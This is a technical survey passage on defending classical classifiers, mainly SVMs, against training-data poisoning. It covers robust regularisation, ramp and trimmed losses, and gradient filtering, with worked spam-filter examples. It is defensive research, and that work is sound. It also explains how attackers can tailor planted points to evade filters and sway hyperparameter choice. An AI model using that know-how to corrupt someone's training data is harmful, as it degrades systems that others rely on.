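3. Test several contamination fractions, such as 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and report the number of bad examples as well. State whether they replace clean examples or come on top of them. Each time, repeat the whole training procedure, including the scaling of the inputs and the choice of λ, since bad data can distort these steps as well. Use several random training sets and report how much the results vary between them.

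4. Aim the attack at the defence in use. If a filter removes inputs beyond a certain distance, plant examples just inside it. If the SVM has a Gaussian kernel, use an attack designed for that kernel. Run more than one attack and report the most harmful result, with random label flips for comparison.

5. Assume at first that the attacker knows the training data and the defence, then repeat the test with an attacker who has only a similar sample. The second result may not be much better. When Biggio and colleagues disguised malicious PDF files to get them past a trained SVM, an attacker with a substitute model built from 100 files succeeded only slightly less often than one who knew the real model. Those attacks came after training, so poisoning needs its own comparison.

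6. Report the overall damage as the error on clean test data before and after poisoning. Give it separately for each class and for any small group that matters, such as the users who write in another language.

7. Report the damage to single predictions separately. Choose test points that an attacker would care about, and for each one search for the fewest changes to the training data that reverse the retrained SVM's decision. List the lowest numbers as well as the average, because an attacker can pick the easiest target. If one fraudulent message out of 10,000 gets through, the overall error rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

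## Choosing the regularisation strength when data may be poisoned

Raising λ tightens the η/λ bound on how far bad data can move a score, but it also makes the classifier simpler and eventually less accurate. The usual methods for choosing λ measure only accuracy, and on poisoned data they tend to give a value that is too small.

### Why more data pushes λ down

A learning method is universally consistent if, as the sample grows, its expected loss approaches the lowest that any function can reach. In *Consistency and Robustness of SVMs*, Van Messem specifies that this must hold for every distribution of the data. A fixed penalty hinders this because it continues to rule out complicated boundaries even when plenty of data supports them. The known proofs of universal consistency for SVMs therefore let the regularisation strength λ fall to zero as the sample size n grows.

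Qualitative robustness, another of Hampel's ideas, requires that a slight change in the distribution of the data cause only a slight change in the distribution of the trained model, at every sample size. A slight change can mean small errors in many examples or large errors in a few. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) proves that an SVM has this property if λ is fixed, the kernel is bounded and continuous, and the loss is continuous and convex with a bounded slope, as the hinge loss is. It also proves that, under very mild conditions, the SVM loses the property if λ falls to zero.

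Their counterexample uses regression and only two inputs, and they note that a similar one exists for classification. Suppose all the clean examples lie at x₀ with label +1, and an attacker places a share η at x₁ with label −1. Take a kernel with k(x₀, x₀) = k(x₁, x₁) = 1 and k(x₀, x₁) = 0.5. For λ up to about ½, the clean SVM gives x₁ a score of 0.5. With the planted examples, the score is

0.5 − 0.375 η/λ,

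until it reaches −1 and stays there. With η = 1%, it is 0.46 at λ = 0.1, 0.125 at λ = 0.01 and −1 at λ = 0.001. The label at x₁ changes once λ drops below 0.75η.

Suppose instead that λ = n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. Planted examples that make up 1% of the data then overcome the regularisation at about 2.4 million examples. A share of 0.1% also overcomes it, but only with a thousand times as much data. Because no share is small enough to be harmless at every sample size, the method is not qualitatively robust with this choice of λ.

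But the 1% at x₁ could also be genuine, in which case the best classifier labels them −1 and a universally consistent method must eventually learn to do so. An SVM with λ fixed at 0.01 never does, because its score at x₁ stays near 0.125 however much data arrives. The training data are identical in both cases, so an SVM that can learn small genuine groups from enough data will also learn planted ones. Hable and Christmann (2013), in *Robustness Versus Consistency in Ill-Posed Classification and Regression Problems*, describe this conflict between robustness and consistency as a general feature of ill-posed problems, in which a tiny change in the distribution can change the best solution a lot.

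Fixing λ gives little protection by itself, because the theorem also holds for λ = 0.000001, where the η/λ bound is too large to be useful. Fixing C instead does not meet the theorem's condition, because λ then shrinks as n grows.

In practice people usually choose λ from the data, so an attacker who poisons the data can influence λ as well as the fitted model. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, bound the change in an SVM's predictions when the data distribution, λ and the kernel all change slightly, with a separate contribution from each. In the example with two inputs, planted examples making up 1% of the data lower the score at x₁ from 0.5 to 0.125 when λ = 0.01. If they also lead the user to cut λ to 0.001, the score drops to −1.

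### How cross-validation rewards fitting the poison

Five-fold cross-validation splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The user then picks the regularisation strength λ with the lowest average error. If the data are poisoned, every part contains poisoned examples, so a model that has learned the attacker's labels gets a lower measured error by predicting them.

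Suppose a spam filter without an intercept learns from 10,000 messages with three features. An attacker has planted 200 copies of a newsletter with the wrong label, and the training set also contains 100 correctly labelled copies.

| Group | Messages | y·x |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 9,200 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Messages in another language | 500 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Newsletter, correct label | 100 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
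| Newsletter, planted | 200 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) |

The SVM can be solved exactly here. A negative value of y f(x) means the example is misclassified. For the values of λ below, y f(x) is 1 for the main group. For the other language, it is −0.6 + 0.016/λ, up to a maximum of 1. For the correctly labelled newsletters, it is 0.6 − 0.0032/λ, down to a minimum of −1.

| λ | Other language | Newsletter | Cross-validation error | Error on clean data |
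|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.44 | 0.57 | 7% | 5.1% |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.28 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.0025 | 1 | −0.68 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | −1 | 1% | 1.0% |

Cross-validation gives the best scores to the last two rows, where the filter misclassifies every genuine newsletter. At λ = 0.01 the filter makes no mistakes on clean data, but cross-validation counts its predictions on the 200 planted messages as errors.

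### Learning λ on trusted data

The obvious remedy is to measure the error on data that the attacker could not touch. A group at Imperial College London tested this in a series of papers, of which the most complete is by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. Their defender trains on poisoned data but chooses λ on a small trusted set. Their attacker knows everything, including the trusted set, but can only change the training data. Together they solve

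min over λ of max over the planted points of the loss on the trusted set,

where the loss belongs to the model trained on the poisoned data with that λ.

Like the attack on SVMs by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, this one alters the pixels of mislabelled training images step by step. But each step changes the pixels to raise the loss on the trusted set and also adjusts λ to lower that loss. This produces a good attack, though not necessarily the best one.

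The 2023 experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks, not SVMs. The three tasks were to distinguish the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST, trousers and pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%) of the training images. The table gives the logistic regression results, averaged over ten random splits.

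| Penalty | Test error without an attack | Test error as poisoning increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Chosen by cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Large fixed value | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned on trusted data | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, ending close to the large fixed value |

The learned λ grew with the share of poisoned images and then levelled off, so the user faces the drawbacks of strong regularisation only when there is an attack.

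The neural networks showed the same pattern, and regularisation helped them more than it helped logistic regression. In an earlier paper, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from fish, using 512 training images and 171 trusted images. With a very weak penalty, 85 planted images (16.6%) raised the test error to as much as 12%. With a large fixed penalty, the error started higher but stayed nearly constant. With a separate learned penalty for each layer, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poisoning.

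An L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso) reduced the damage about as much as an L2 penalty on ‖w‖². This is a little surprising, because L1 does not necessarily make a learning algorithm stable. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the regularisation strength on trusted data. At a large fixed strength, however, L2 kept the ranking of the most important features more stable under attack than L1 did.

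With learned λ, a larger trusted set lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 but raised it on the digits and clothes. It probably raised the error because the attacker in these experiments also used the trusted set, and more data made the attack work better on new images. This is a much stronger reason to keep the trusted set secret than to keep it small.

Clean trusted data also can't help against a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't change the error on clean data, so a sweep over λ would give no reason to raise λ. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found that stronger regularisation made backdoors in image classifiers less successful but always lowered test performance. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 raised both the training accuracy and the backdoor's success.

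### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier experiments had made regularisation look nearly useless against poisoning. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Huang Xiao and others, 2015) found L2 slightly more robust than L1, but all the linear classifiers it tested were very vulnerable. It kept λ the same however many points the attacker planted. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also fixed C at 1 throughout their 2012 attack on SVMs.

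Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this approach overly pessimistic, since a defender with trusted data would raise λ as the attack grew. Their results support this, since the λ chosen on clean data did badly and the learned λ did well against the same kind of attack. However, the pessimistic assessment is correct for anyone who chooses λ once and never changes it. It may even be too optimistic for someone who runs cross-validation on poisoned data, which the experiments did not test.

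Other disagreements arise because studies assume different attackers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention an experiment by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang on a linear SVM, in which stronger regularisation sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. The attacker in that experiment had to get past a detector, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

### A procedure for choosing λ

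1. Collect trusted data, for instance from sources whose integrity someone can check, or by labelling a random sample by hand. Keep these data out of the training set and reserve part of them for the final measurement. The sample must be large enough to include the small groups that matter. In the spam example, 100 trusted messages would contain only one newsletter on average.

2. Train on the suspect data with a range of λ values, each two or three times the last, and measure the error on the trusted data for each class and group. Scale the inputs to length at most one first. If the software uses C, recalculate it whenever n changes.

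3. For each λ, divide the largest plausible η by λ and count the trusted examples whose scores are further from zero than the result. If small input errors are also a concern, note the movement budget of 2λ‖w‖ per point.

4. Choose the largest λ whose trusted error is no worse than the lowest, allowing for sampling error. Record any accuracy lost, and which group lost it. If the guarantee is still too weak, consider a larger λ and record what that costs too.

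5. Repeat the sweep when new data arrive. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, advise organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust such settings regularly.

Suppose the owner of the spam filter has 980 trusted messages in the same proportions as the clean data: 920 from the main group, 50 in the other language and 10 newsletters. The sweep gives the clean errors in the table above, so λ = 0.025 and λ = 0.01 both give zero errors.

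With η = 2%, the bound is 0.8 at λ = 0.025 and 2 at λ = 0.01. The main group's scores have size 1, so at λ = 0.025, 94% of the trusted messages are certain to get the same label as under the clean model, while at λ = 0.01 none are. However, the larger λ leaves messages in the other language only 0.04 from being misclassified. A finer sweep gives a compromise at λ = 0.021, where the bound is 0.95 and those messages have a score of 0.16.

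Raising λ to 0.1 would cut the bound to 0.2 but lower accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The filter would misclassify every message in the other language and no others, which the average accuracy does not show.

A larger attack narrows the range of usable λ. With 200 planted newsletters, any λ above 0.0053 keeps the genuine ones correctly classified. If the attacker replaces another 300 messages from the main group with planted newsletters, λ must exceed 0.021, while messages in the other language are still classified correctly only if λ is below 0.027. Beyond 600 planted newsletters, no λ gets both groups right. The penalty resists groups with little combined pull, and by then the pull of the planted messages exceeds that of the genuine newsletters by more than the pull of the entire other-language group.

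### Without trusted data

Models are hard to compare on contaminated data, even when they have been fitted robustly. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulated a regression in which 5% of the errors came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. On test data with the same contamination, the true coefficients and a fitted model appeared equally good, whether or not the model was fitted robustly, although the true coefficients were better on clean data. Leaving out the largest 5% of losses put the true coefficients ahead, but Werner points out that trimming cannot identify contaminated points that look ordinary.

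Counting classification errors on the validation data is safer than averaging losses, because no single example can dominate a count. If a share η of the validation data is poisoned, a difference of more than η between two models' measured error rates shows which model is better on clean data, apart from sampling error. Smaller differences could be entirely due to the poisoned data.

This suggests choosing the largest λ whose cross-validation error is within η of the lowest. In the spam example the lowest error is 1%, so with η = 2% the limit is 3%, and the rule picks λ = 0.025 from the table. That choice does well, but in other cases the error on clean data can be up to 2η/(1 − η) above that of the best λ, or about four percentage points when η = 2%.

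The rule also needs a value for η, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) criticise most defences for assuming that the defender knows this fraction, and warn that a wrong estimate can harm models trained on either poisoned or clean data. An upper limit based on how the data were collected is easier to justify than an estimate. For example, if no single sender supplies more than 1% of the mail and at most two senders are likely to be hostile, 2% is a reasonable upper limit for η.

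With such a limit, one can also set λ without validation data. Setting λ = η/s protects every score further than s from zero, which gives λ = 0.04 for η = 2% and s = 0.5. In the spam example, a model trained with this λ would misclassify all 500 messages in the other language, and without trusted labels the owner would have no reliable way of finding out.

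## Replacing the hinge loss with a bounded loss

A stronger penalty limits how far planted examples can move a score, but it also makes the SVM stop fitting small groups of genuine examples. Another remedy is to cap the loss, so that one example can add at most a fixed amount to the objective, however badly the model fits it.

### The ramp loss

The most common capped version of the hinge loss is the ramp loss,

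min(1, max(0, 1 − y f(x))).

The ramp loss equals the hinge loss for correctly classified points and 1 for all misclassified ones. A point at y f(x) = −100 therefore has a loss of 1 instead of 101. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) writes the ramp loss as a difference of two hinge losses. With z = y f(x), it is max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, −z). When z is negative, the second term cancels the growth of the first.

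Statisticians have long used bounded losses in redescending M-estimators. The slope of such a loss grows with the error at first, then falls back to zero for large errors. A redescending loss therefore removes the influence of a distant point, which Huber's loss only limits. Tukey's biweight, for example, has the slope t(1 − t²/k²)² for errors t up to k in size, and zero beyond. For the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 and k = 5, it gives an estimate of 2.5, the mean of the four good values.

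The ramp loss has a nonzero slope only for points between the boundary and the margin, so misclassified points are not support vectors. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) gives both the smaller number of support vectors and robustness to outliers as reasons for using this loss.

In the section on breakdown points, one outlier at y·x = −100 reversed the predictions of an SVM trained with 99 clean points at y·x = 1. The table compares the hinge loss and the bounded loss on these data, with λ = 0.01 and no intercept.

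| Weight w | Objective with the hinge loss | Objective with the ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct direction) | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 (reversed) | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The reversed classifier has the lowest objective under the hinge loss, but the correct one has a much lower objective under the ramp loss. The outlier adds 1 to the correct classifier's total loss, while misclassifying the clean points adds 99 to the reversed classifier's. An attacker would need 50 such outliers among the 100 points to reverse the best solution under the ramp loss.

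Zhao and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds a cap, the angular breakdown point is at least δ divided by four times the cap. Here δ is again the gap between the lowest clean objective and the lowest one among weights at least 90° off. In this example, δ is 0.99 without the outlier, so the guarantee is about 25%, compared with 2.25% for the hinge loss with clipped inputs. The bounded-loss guarantee also holds for inputs of any length.

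They also tested a bounded, S-shaped loss on simulated data with ten features and 100 training points. One point was an outlier on the wrong side, up to 250 times as far out as the centre of its class. The bounded loss never broke down in 100 repetitions, and its error stayed close to the lowest possible. The SVM, logistic regression and AdaBoost broke down in most repetitions at the largest distance.

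A strong penalty can undo the benefit of the cap. In the example with 1% planted data from the section on margins, the SVM misclassified a small clean group at (0.1, 0) for every λ. With the ramp loss, the best solution classifies this group correctly only if λ is below about 0.004. Above that, the penalty keeps the weights so small that the clean points have a loss close to 1 even when they are classified correctly. The planted points lie ten times further out, so a small weight in the wrong direction reduces their loss much more.

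### Why the starting point matters

The ramp loss is not convex, so a training algorithm can get stuck in a solution that is far from the best, such as the reversed classifier in the table. At w = −0.01, all 99 clean points are misclassified and lie on the flat part of the loss. Raising w slightly increases the outlier's loss without reducing theirs. The objective has to rise from 0.99 to 1 before it can fall to 0.02, so an algorithm that only accepts improvements will never reach the better solution.

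The natural starting point is the ordinary SVM's solution, which is this reversed classifier. The biweight has the same problem. If the search for the centre of 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 starts at 500, it stays there because the other four values are too far away to affect it. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers only the best solution, and they leave open whether local solutions are robust.

An exact search for the best solution gives every training point a yes-or-no variable that records whether its loss is capped, but n points allow 2ⁿ combinations. *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) describes exact training on large data sets as a problem researchers are still working on, and *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) notes that non-convex losses can make computing times prohibitive.

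Most methods therefore search locally and try to choose a good starting point. The method in *Homotopy Continuation Approaches* (2015) starts from the ordinary SVM and gradually reduces the influence of points that look like outliers. This does not help in the 100-point example, where the points that look like outliers are the clean ones. An SVM trained on clipped inputs is a better starting point there because it already has a positive w. It also helps to run the search from several random starting points and keep the solution with the lowest objective.

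### The robust (ν, μ)-SVM

Instead of capping the loss, one can leave the worst-fitted points out of it. Kanamori and colleagues do this in their robust (ν, μ)-SVM, which minimises

½‖w‖² − (ν − μ)ρ + (1/n) Σ vᵢ max(0, ρ − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Each vᵢ is 1 if the method keeps point i and 0 if the method drops it, and at most a share μ of the data may be dropped. Training also chooses the threshold ρ, which replaces the 1 in the hinge loss. With μ = 0 this is the ν-SVM, a version of the ordinary SVM that uses ν instead of C.

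The two parameters act as cut-offs in a ranking of the training points from worst to best by negative margin, −y f(x). For a fixed classifier, the last two terms reduce to the sum of the negative margins from rank μn + 1 to rank νn, divided by n. With 1,000 points, μ = 5% and ν = 30%, the method ignores the 50 worst points and tries to improve the margins of the next 250. The share of support vectors is at least ν − μ.

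In the 100-point example with ν = 20%, the ν-SVM learns w = 0 without trimming. With trimming at μ = 1%, it drops the outlier and learns w = 0.19, which classifies every clean point correctly.

The training algorithm alternates between choosing the points to drop and fitting the classifier:

1. Start with some classifier and rank the training points by their negative margins.
2. Mark the worst μn points.
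3. Solve a convex problem in which the marked points have no influence as long as their y f(x) stays at or below ρ.
4. Rank the points again with the new classifier, and repeat until the objective stops falling.

The objective never rises and there are only finitely many ways to mark the points, so the algorithm stops, though perhaps at a local solution. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2017), by the same three researchers, compares local solutions with exact ones on data sets of 40 points with 10% of the labels flipped. A single start was nearly always enough when the classes overlapped little, but five or ten random starts greatly improved the results when they overlapped more. The local search was more than 50 times faster than the exact method. Random flips are a mild test, however, since they don't create extreme inputs like the outlier at −100.

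### The breakdown theorem

Unlike an SVM with a fixed λ, the (ν, μ)-SVM has no built-in limit on the length of its weights, so it can break down in the ordinary sense. Let r be the share of the smaller class in the clean data. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded when an attacker replaces any share μ of the data, provided that

μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

If the second condition fails, some attack of that size makes the weights grow without limit.

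Counting the points left in the smaller class explains the conditions. The attacker can relabel a share μ of the data, all from this class, and the method may then mistakenly drop another share μ from it, leaving r − 2μ. The solution needs the kept points from each class to make up at least (ν − μ)/2 of the data, which gives the second condition.

With a bounded kernel, the same conditions also protect the intercept if the second inequality is strict. With an unbounded kernel such as the linear one, the full guarantee for the intercept also requires ν − μ > 2μ. Both requirements can hold only if μ is below r/3. If 40% of the clean mail is spam and μ = 5%, a linear filter can use any ν − μ between 10% and 60%. If 10% is spam and μ = 4%, no choice of ν satisfies both requirements.

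Kanamori and colleagues conclude that the breakdown point, which they define as the largest tolerable share of bad data, equals μ under these conditions. They prove that it is at least μ, then show that it is no higher by constructing data sets in which one more bad point causes breakdown. On other data, the weights can withstand a larger share. For example, if the classes are equally large, μ = 10% and ν = 30%, then by the counting argument the weights stay bounded until 30% of the data are bad.

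The theorem also does not constrain the direction of the weights. By the same argument, if the classes are balanced, a ν-SVM with μ = 0 and ν = 20% has bounded weights even when up to 40% of the data is bad. Yet in the 100-point example, one outlier made this method useless. The conditions on ν and μ are therefore best used to rule out bad settings.

An experiment by Kanamori and colleagues supports this use. They took 200 points in two interlocking spirals, replaced a share μ of them with random outliers and trained the method with the correct μ. When ν and μ violated the second condition, the weights became large and the worst test error was close to 50%.

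They also compared three methods on real data after changing some positive labels in the training set to negative. They chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation on the corrupted data. The table gives the test errors of linear classifiers trained on 1,000 e-mails, about 39% of which were originally labelled spam.

| Training labels changed | Ordinary ν-SVM | Ramp loss | Robust (ν, μ)-SVM |
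|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 25.6% | 24.0% | 20.1% |

Both robust methods helped, but with 15% of the labels changed, which left nearly four in ten spam messages mislabelled, they still made more than twice as many errors as on clean data. The differences were smaller with a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, on a breast cancer data set with 15% of the labels changed, the robust (ν, μ)-SVM had an error of 16.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary SVM's 15.0%. A bounded loss therefore does not reliably improve the results when the bad points are ordinary inputs with wrong labels and the settings are chosen using corrupted data.

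### Trimming in regression

Trimming has a direct counterpart in regression. The sparse least trimmed squares estimator of Alfons and colleagues minimises the sum of the h smallest squared errors plus the lasso penalty hλ Σ|wⱼ|. It has a breakdown point of

(n − h + 1)/n,

which is 26% for n = 100 and h = 75. With h = n it is the ordinary lasso, and the formula gives 1/n.

In the section on breakdown points, one point at x = 1,000, y = 1,000,000 moved the lasso's slope from 0.95 to 999.9. With h = 75, the slope stays at 0.95, because a slope near 1,000 would fit that point well but at least 74 others badly.

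The algorithm fits the lasso to h points, calculates the errors of all n points, keeps the h points with the smallest errors and repeats. It too can end in a local solution, so the choice of starting subset matters. If 25 of 100 points are bad, only one subset of 75 is clean, and a random draw will almost never produce it. But three random points are all clean about 42% of the time. Alfons and colleagues therefore fit the lasso to three random points and start from the 75 points with the smallest errors under that fit. They do this 500 times, run two steps from each start, and continue only with the ten best.

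They recommend h = 75% of the data, and advise against going below half because the model should fit the majority. If only 5% of the points are bad, h = 75% discards many good ones, which makes the estimate less precise. A second step recovers most of these good points. It estimates the normal spread of the errors from the trimmed fit, removes only points whose errors are more than about 2.24 standard deviations from the centre, and fits the lasso again to the rest. On clean, normally distributed data, this removes about 2.5% of the points.

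Alfons and colleagues also recalculate the means and standard deviations used for scaling from the retained points each time.

### Choosing how much to trim

If μ is too small, the remaining outliers keep their full influence. For example, if two of the 100 points are outliers at −100, with ν = 20% and μ = 1%, the (ν, μ)-SVM drops one outlier and the other forces w to zero. As with λ, setting μ from an upper limit on the contamination is therefore safer than setting it from a best guess.

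This limit also narrows the search for ν. Suppose 40% of the training mail is labelled spam and at most 5% of the data is bad. Then spam makes up between 35% and 45% of the clean mail. At μ = 5%, any ν − μ below 50% certainly meets the main condition, and values above 70% are not worth trying. If no upper limit on the bad share is available, Kanamori and colleagues assume that it is at most half the smaller class. The true share of that class then lies between two thirds and twice the observed share, capped at one half.

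The training data may also help in setting μ. Kanamori and colleagues discuss a related method that can partially drop points, because the vᵢ can be fractions. Its developers reported that all the vᵢ fall below 1 once μ exceeds the true share of outliers. Kanamori and colleagues find this plausible when a clear gap separates the margins of good and bad points. An attacker can remove that gap by planting less extreme points.

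The ramp loss has no μ, but it needs a suitable λ and cap. In *Global Model Selection via Solution Paths for Robust Support Vector Machine*, Zhai, Gu and colleagues (2025) note that the performance of the ramp loss depends heavily on both, and that a fine search over them takes a great deal of computation.

Trusted data remain the best guide, as they were for λ, provided they include the small groups, which excessive trimming harms first. Li and Bradic (2015) point out in *Boosting in the presence of outliers* that a small but genuine subgroup can look like a set of outliers.

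The spam example from the previous section shows how this happens. The 10,000 training messages include 200 planted newsletters and 500 genuine messages in another language. Suppose the owner sets μ = 7% to be safe and starts with a filter that uses only the first feature. Both groups have y f(x) = −0.6, the lowest value in the data, so the method drops all 700 messages. It then fits the rest perfectly and stops. Dropping these messages removes the attack, but the resulting filter misclassifies every message in the other language.

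The ramp loss cannot distinguish these groups either. Its best solution classifies the genuine newsletters correctly when λ is above 0.0027, compared with 0.0053 for the hinge loss, but classifies the other language correctly only when λ is below 0.013, compared with 0.027. Capping the loss halves both limits, so the range of λ that works for both groups still spans a factor of about five. If the search starts with the filter that uses only the first feature, the filter does not learn the other language at any λ, because all 500 messages lie on the flat part of the loss.

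The owner of a trimmed model should look at the dropped points before accepting the model. If those points share a language, sender or region, someone should check a sample of their labels by hand. If the labels are correct, either μ is too large or the search started from a poor initial point.

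## Down-weighting suspicious training points

A bounded loss limits the damage from a badly fitted point, but an SVM can fit planted points well if enough of them pull it in the same direction. Their losses can then be lower than those of clean examples. Newer methods from robust statistics therefore examine the points together and look for a direction in which too many of them pull the model.

### Why checking points one at a time fails

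Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A clean point then lies at a distance of about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, and almost always between 97 and 103. An attacker replaces 1% of the points with ones that have the value 1 in every feature. These also lie 100 from the mean, and each of their features is only one standard deviation above average, so neither their distance nor any single feature looks odd.

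The corrupted points make up 1% of the data and lie at a distance of 100, so they move the mean by 1. With a million points, the mean's sampling error is only about 0.1. Taking the median of each feature is slightly worse than taking the mean. Each median moves by only 0.0127, but over 10,000 features this adds up to a distance of 1.27. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, moves by about 1. Tukey proposed a median that considers every direction at once, which would solve the problem, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

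The planted points raise the variance in the direction they share from 1 to about 100. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why an attacker cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. If a share η of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie on average δ/η away in that direction, so they add at least δ²/η to the variance. An attacker who places the points 3 from the mean adds only 0.09 to the variance, but moves the mean by only 0.03.

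Bad points at distance 100 in random directions would be nearly impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. In a dataset of a million points, 10,000 such points would move the mean by about 0.01. An algorithm can therefore leave many bad points in the data, as long as it finds the groups that shift the mean in the same direction.

### The filtering algorithm

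Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors introduced filtering in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and proved that each pass leaves a cleaner sample. A later version, which Diakonikolas and Kane describe, works like this:

1. Discard points that lie much further from the centre than clean points could.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and the direction in which they vary most.
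3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, take the share η of points furthest from the mean in that direction and score each by its squared distance. All other points score zero.
5. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove the points that reach it, and return to step 2.

In the example with a million points, the planted points score 99² = 9,801, while clean points almost never score above 40. A single pass therefore has more than a 99% chance of removing every planted point and no clean points.

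The limit in step 3 has to allow for the sample size. With a million clean points in 10,000 dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is about 1.2, but with 10,000 points it is about 4.

In harder cases the filter also removes some clean points. But whenever the variance is clearly too large, the bad points account for at least half of the total score, so on average each pass removes at least as many bad points as clean ones. The final error is of order √η if the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and of order η√log(1/η) for normal data. Ignoring constants, these errors are 0.1 and 0.02 at η = 1%, in any number of dimensions.

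An algorithm can reduce points' weights in proportion to their scores instead of removing the points. Its guarantee then no longer depends on chance, but it may need many more passes.

Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published a different method in the same year. After the most distant points are removed, the total variance over all directions is close to its clean value, so at least half of the directions must have nearly normal variance, and the ordinary mean is reliable in them. The method keeps the mean for those directions and repeats the procedure on the other half, which takes about 14 rounds for 10,000 features. For d features, its error contains an extra factor of √log d, which is about 3 when d = 10,000.

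Early filters worked better in theory than in practice. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers at all in many realistic cases, because its thresholds were too cautious. The paper's improved version handles hundreds of dimensions. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives an example where filtering may remove many clean points, although filtering works well when the outliers form a single cluster.

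### Filtering gradients with Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the filter from robust mean estimation to classifiers by applying it to gradients, since bad examples influence a model only through their gradients. For the hinge loss, the gradient is −yx, or zero for examples classified correctly by more than the required margin. Sever trains an SVM, computes every example's gradient and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples with the largest squared distances along it, and retrains.

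On the Enron spam data, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features, Sever was compared with filters based on loss, distance or gradient length. The planted examples came from an attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, run with many different settings. Without poisoning, the SVM's test error was 3%. With 1% planted examples, the error under the most harmful attack was 7.34% for Sever and between 13.43% and 20.48% for the alternatives.

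With 3% planted examples, Sever's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.53% in the worst case. In the other six attacks, the first SVM classified some planted examples correctly, so those examples had zero gradients and low outlier scores. They became harmful and detectable only after Sever had removed the other planted examples. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

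These results are somewhat optimistic because Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the regularisation strength on clean data, used the true share of planted examples to decide how many to remove, and added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. For the hinge loss, it allows an excess loss of order η^(1/4), which is 0.32 at η = 1%, before constants.

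A filter that removes the wrong points can do harm. In a regression test on drug data, the planted points had ordinary lengths and losses, so most of the simpler filters removed mainly good points. This raised the share of bad points and made the result worse than with no filter. Attackers have also defeated several common data-cleaning defences by adapting to them.

Sever can also pick the wrong points, as the earlier spam example shows. With λ = 0.025 and no filtering, the SVM classifies all the genuine messages correctly despite the 200 planted newsletters. The table gives the scores from Sever's first round (counting the main group, which lies exactly on the margin, as having zero gradient).

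| Group | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in another language | 500 | 0.80 |
| Newsletter, correct label | 100 | 0.48 |
| Newsletter, planted | 200 | 0.34 |
| Main group | 9,200 | 0.003 |

If the owner removes the top 2%, all 200 removed messages are genuine ones in the other language, and the retrained SVM misclassifies the remaining 300. They were removed because the 500 messages in that language pull in one direction, as an attack would, and outnumber the planted newsletters. Sever's guarantee does not cover such data because it assumes that clean gradients do not vary unusually much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions with large variance.

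### Robust averages during training

Sever filters only after the model has finished training. Diakonikolas and colleagues also considered replacing the average gradient with a robust estimate at every training step, but found that few of the filtering passes removed any points, and each pass takes more computation than an ordinary training step.

In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) list many recent regression methods that use robust gradients or trimming. They extend trimming to time series, where each observation is both an outcome and a predictor of the next, so one bad value corrupts two terms of the loss. Their method, like several they cite, assumes that the number of outliers is known.

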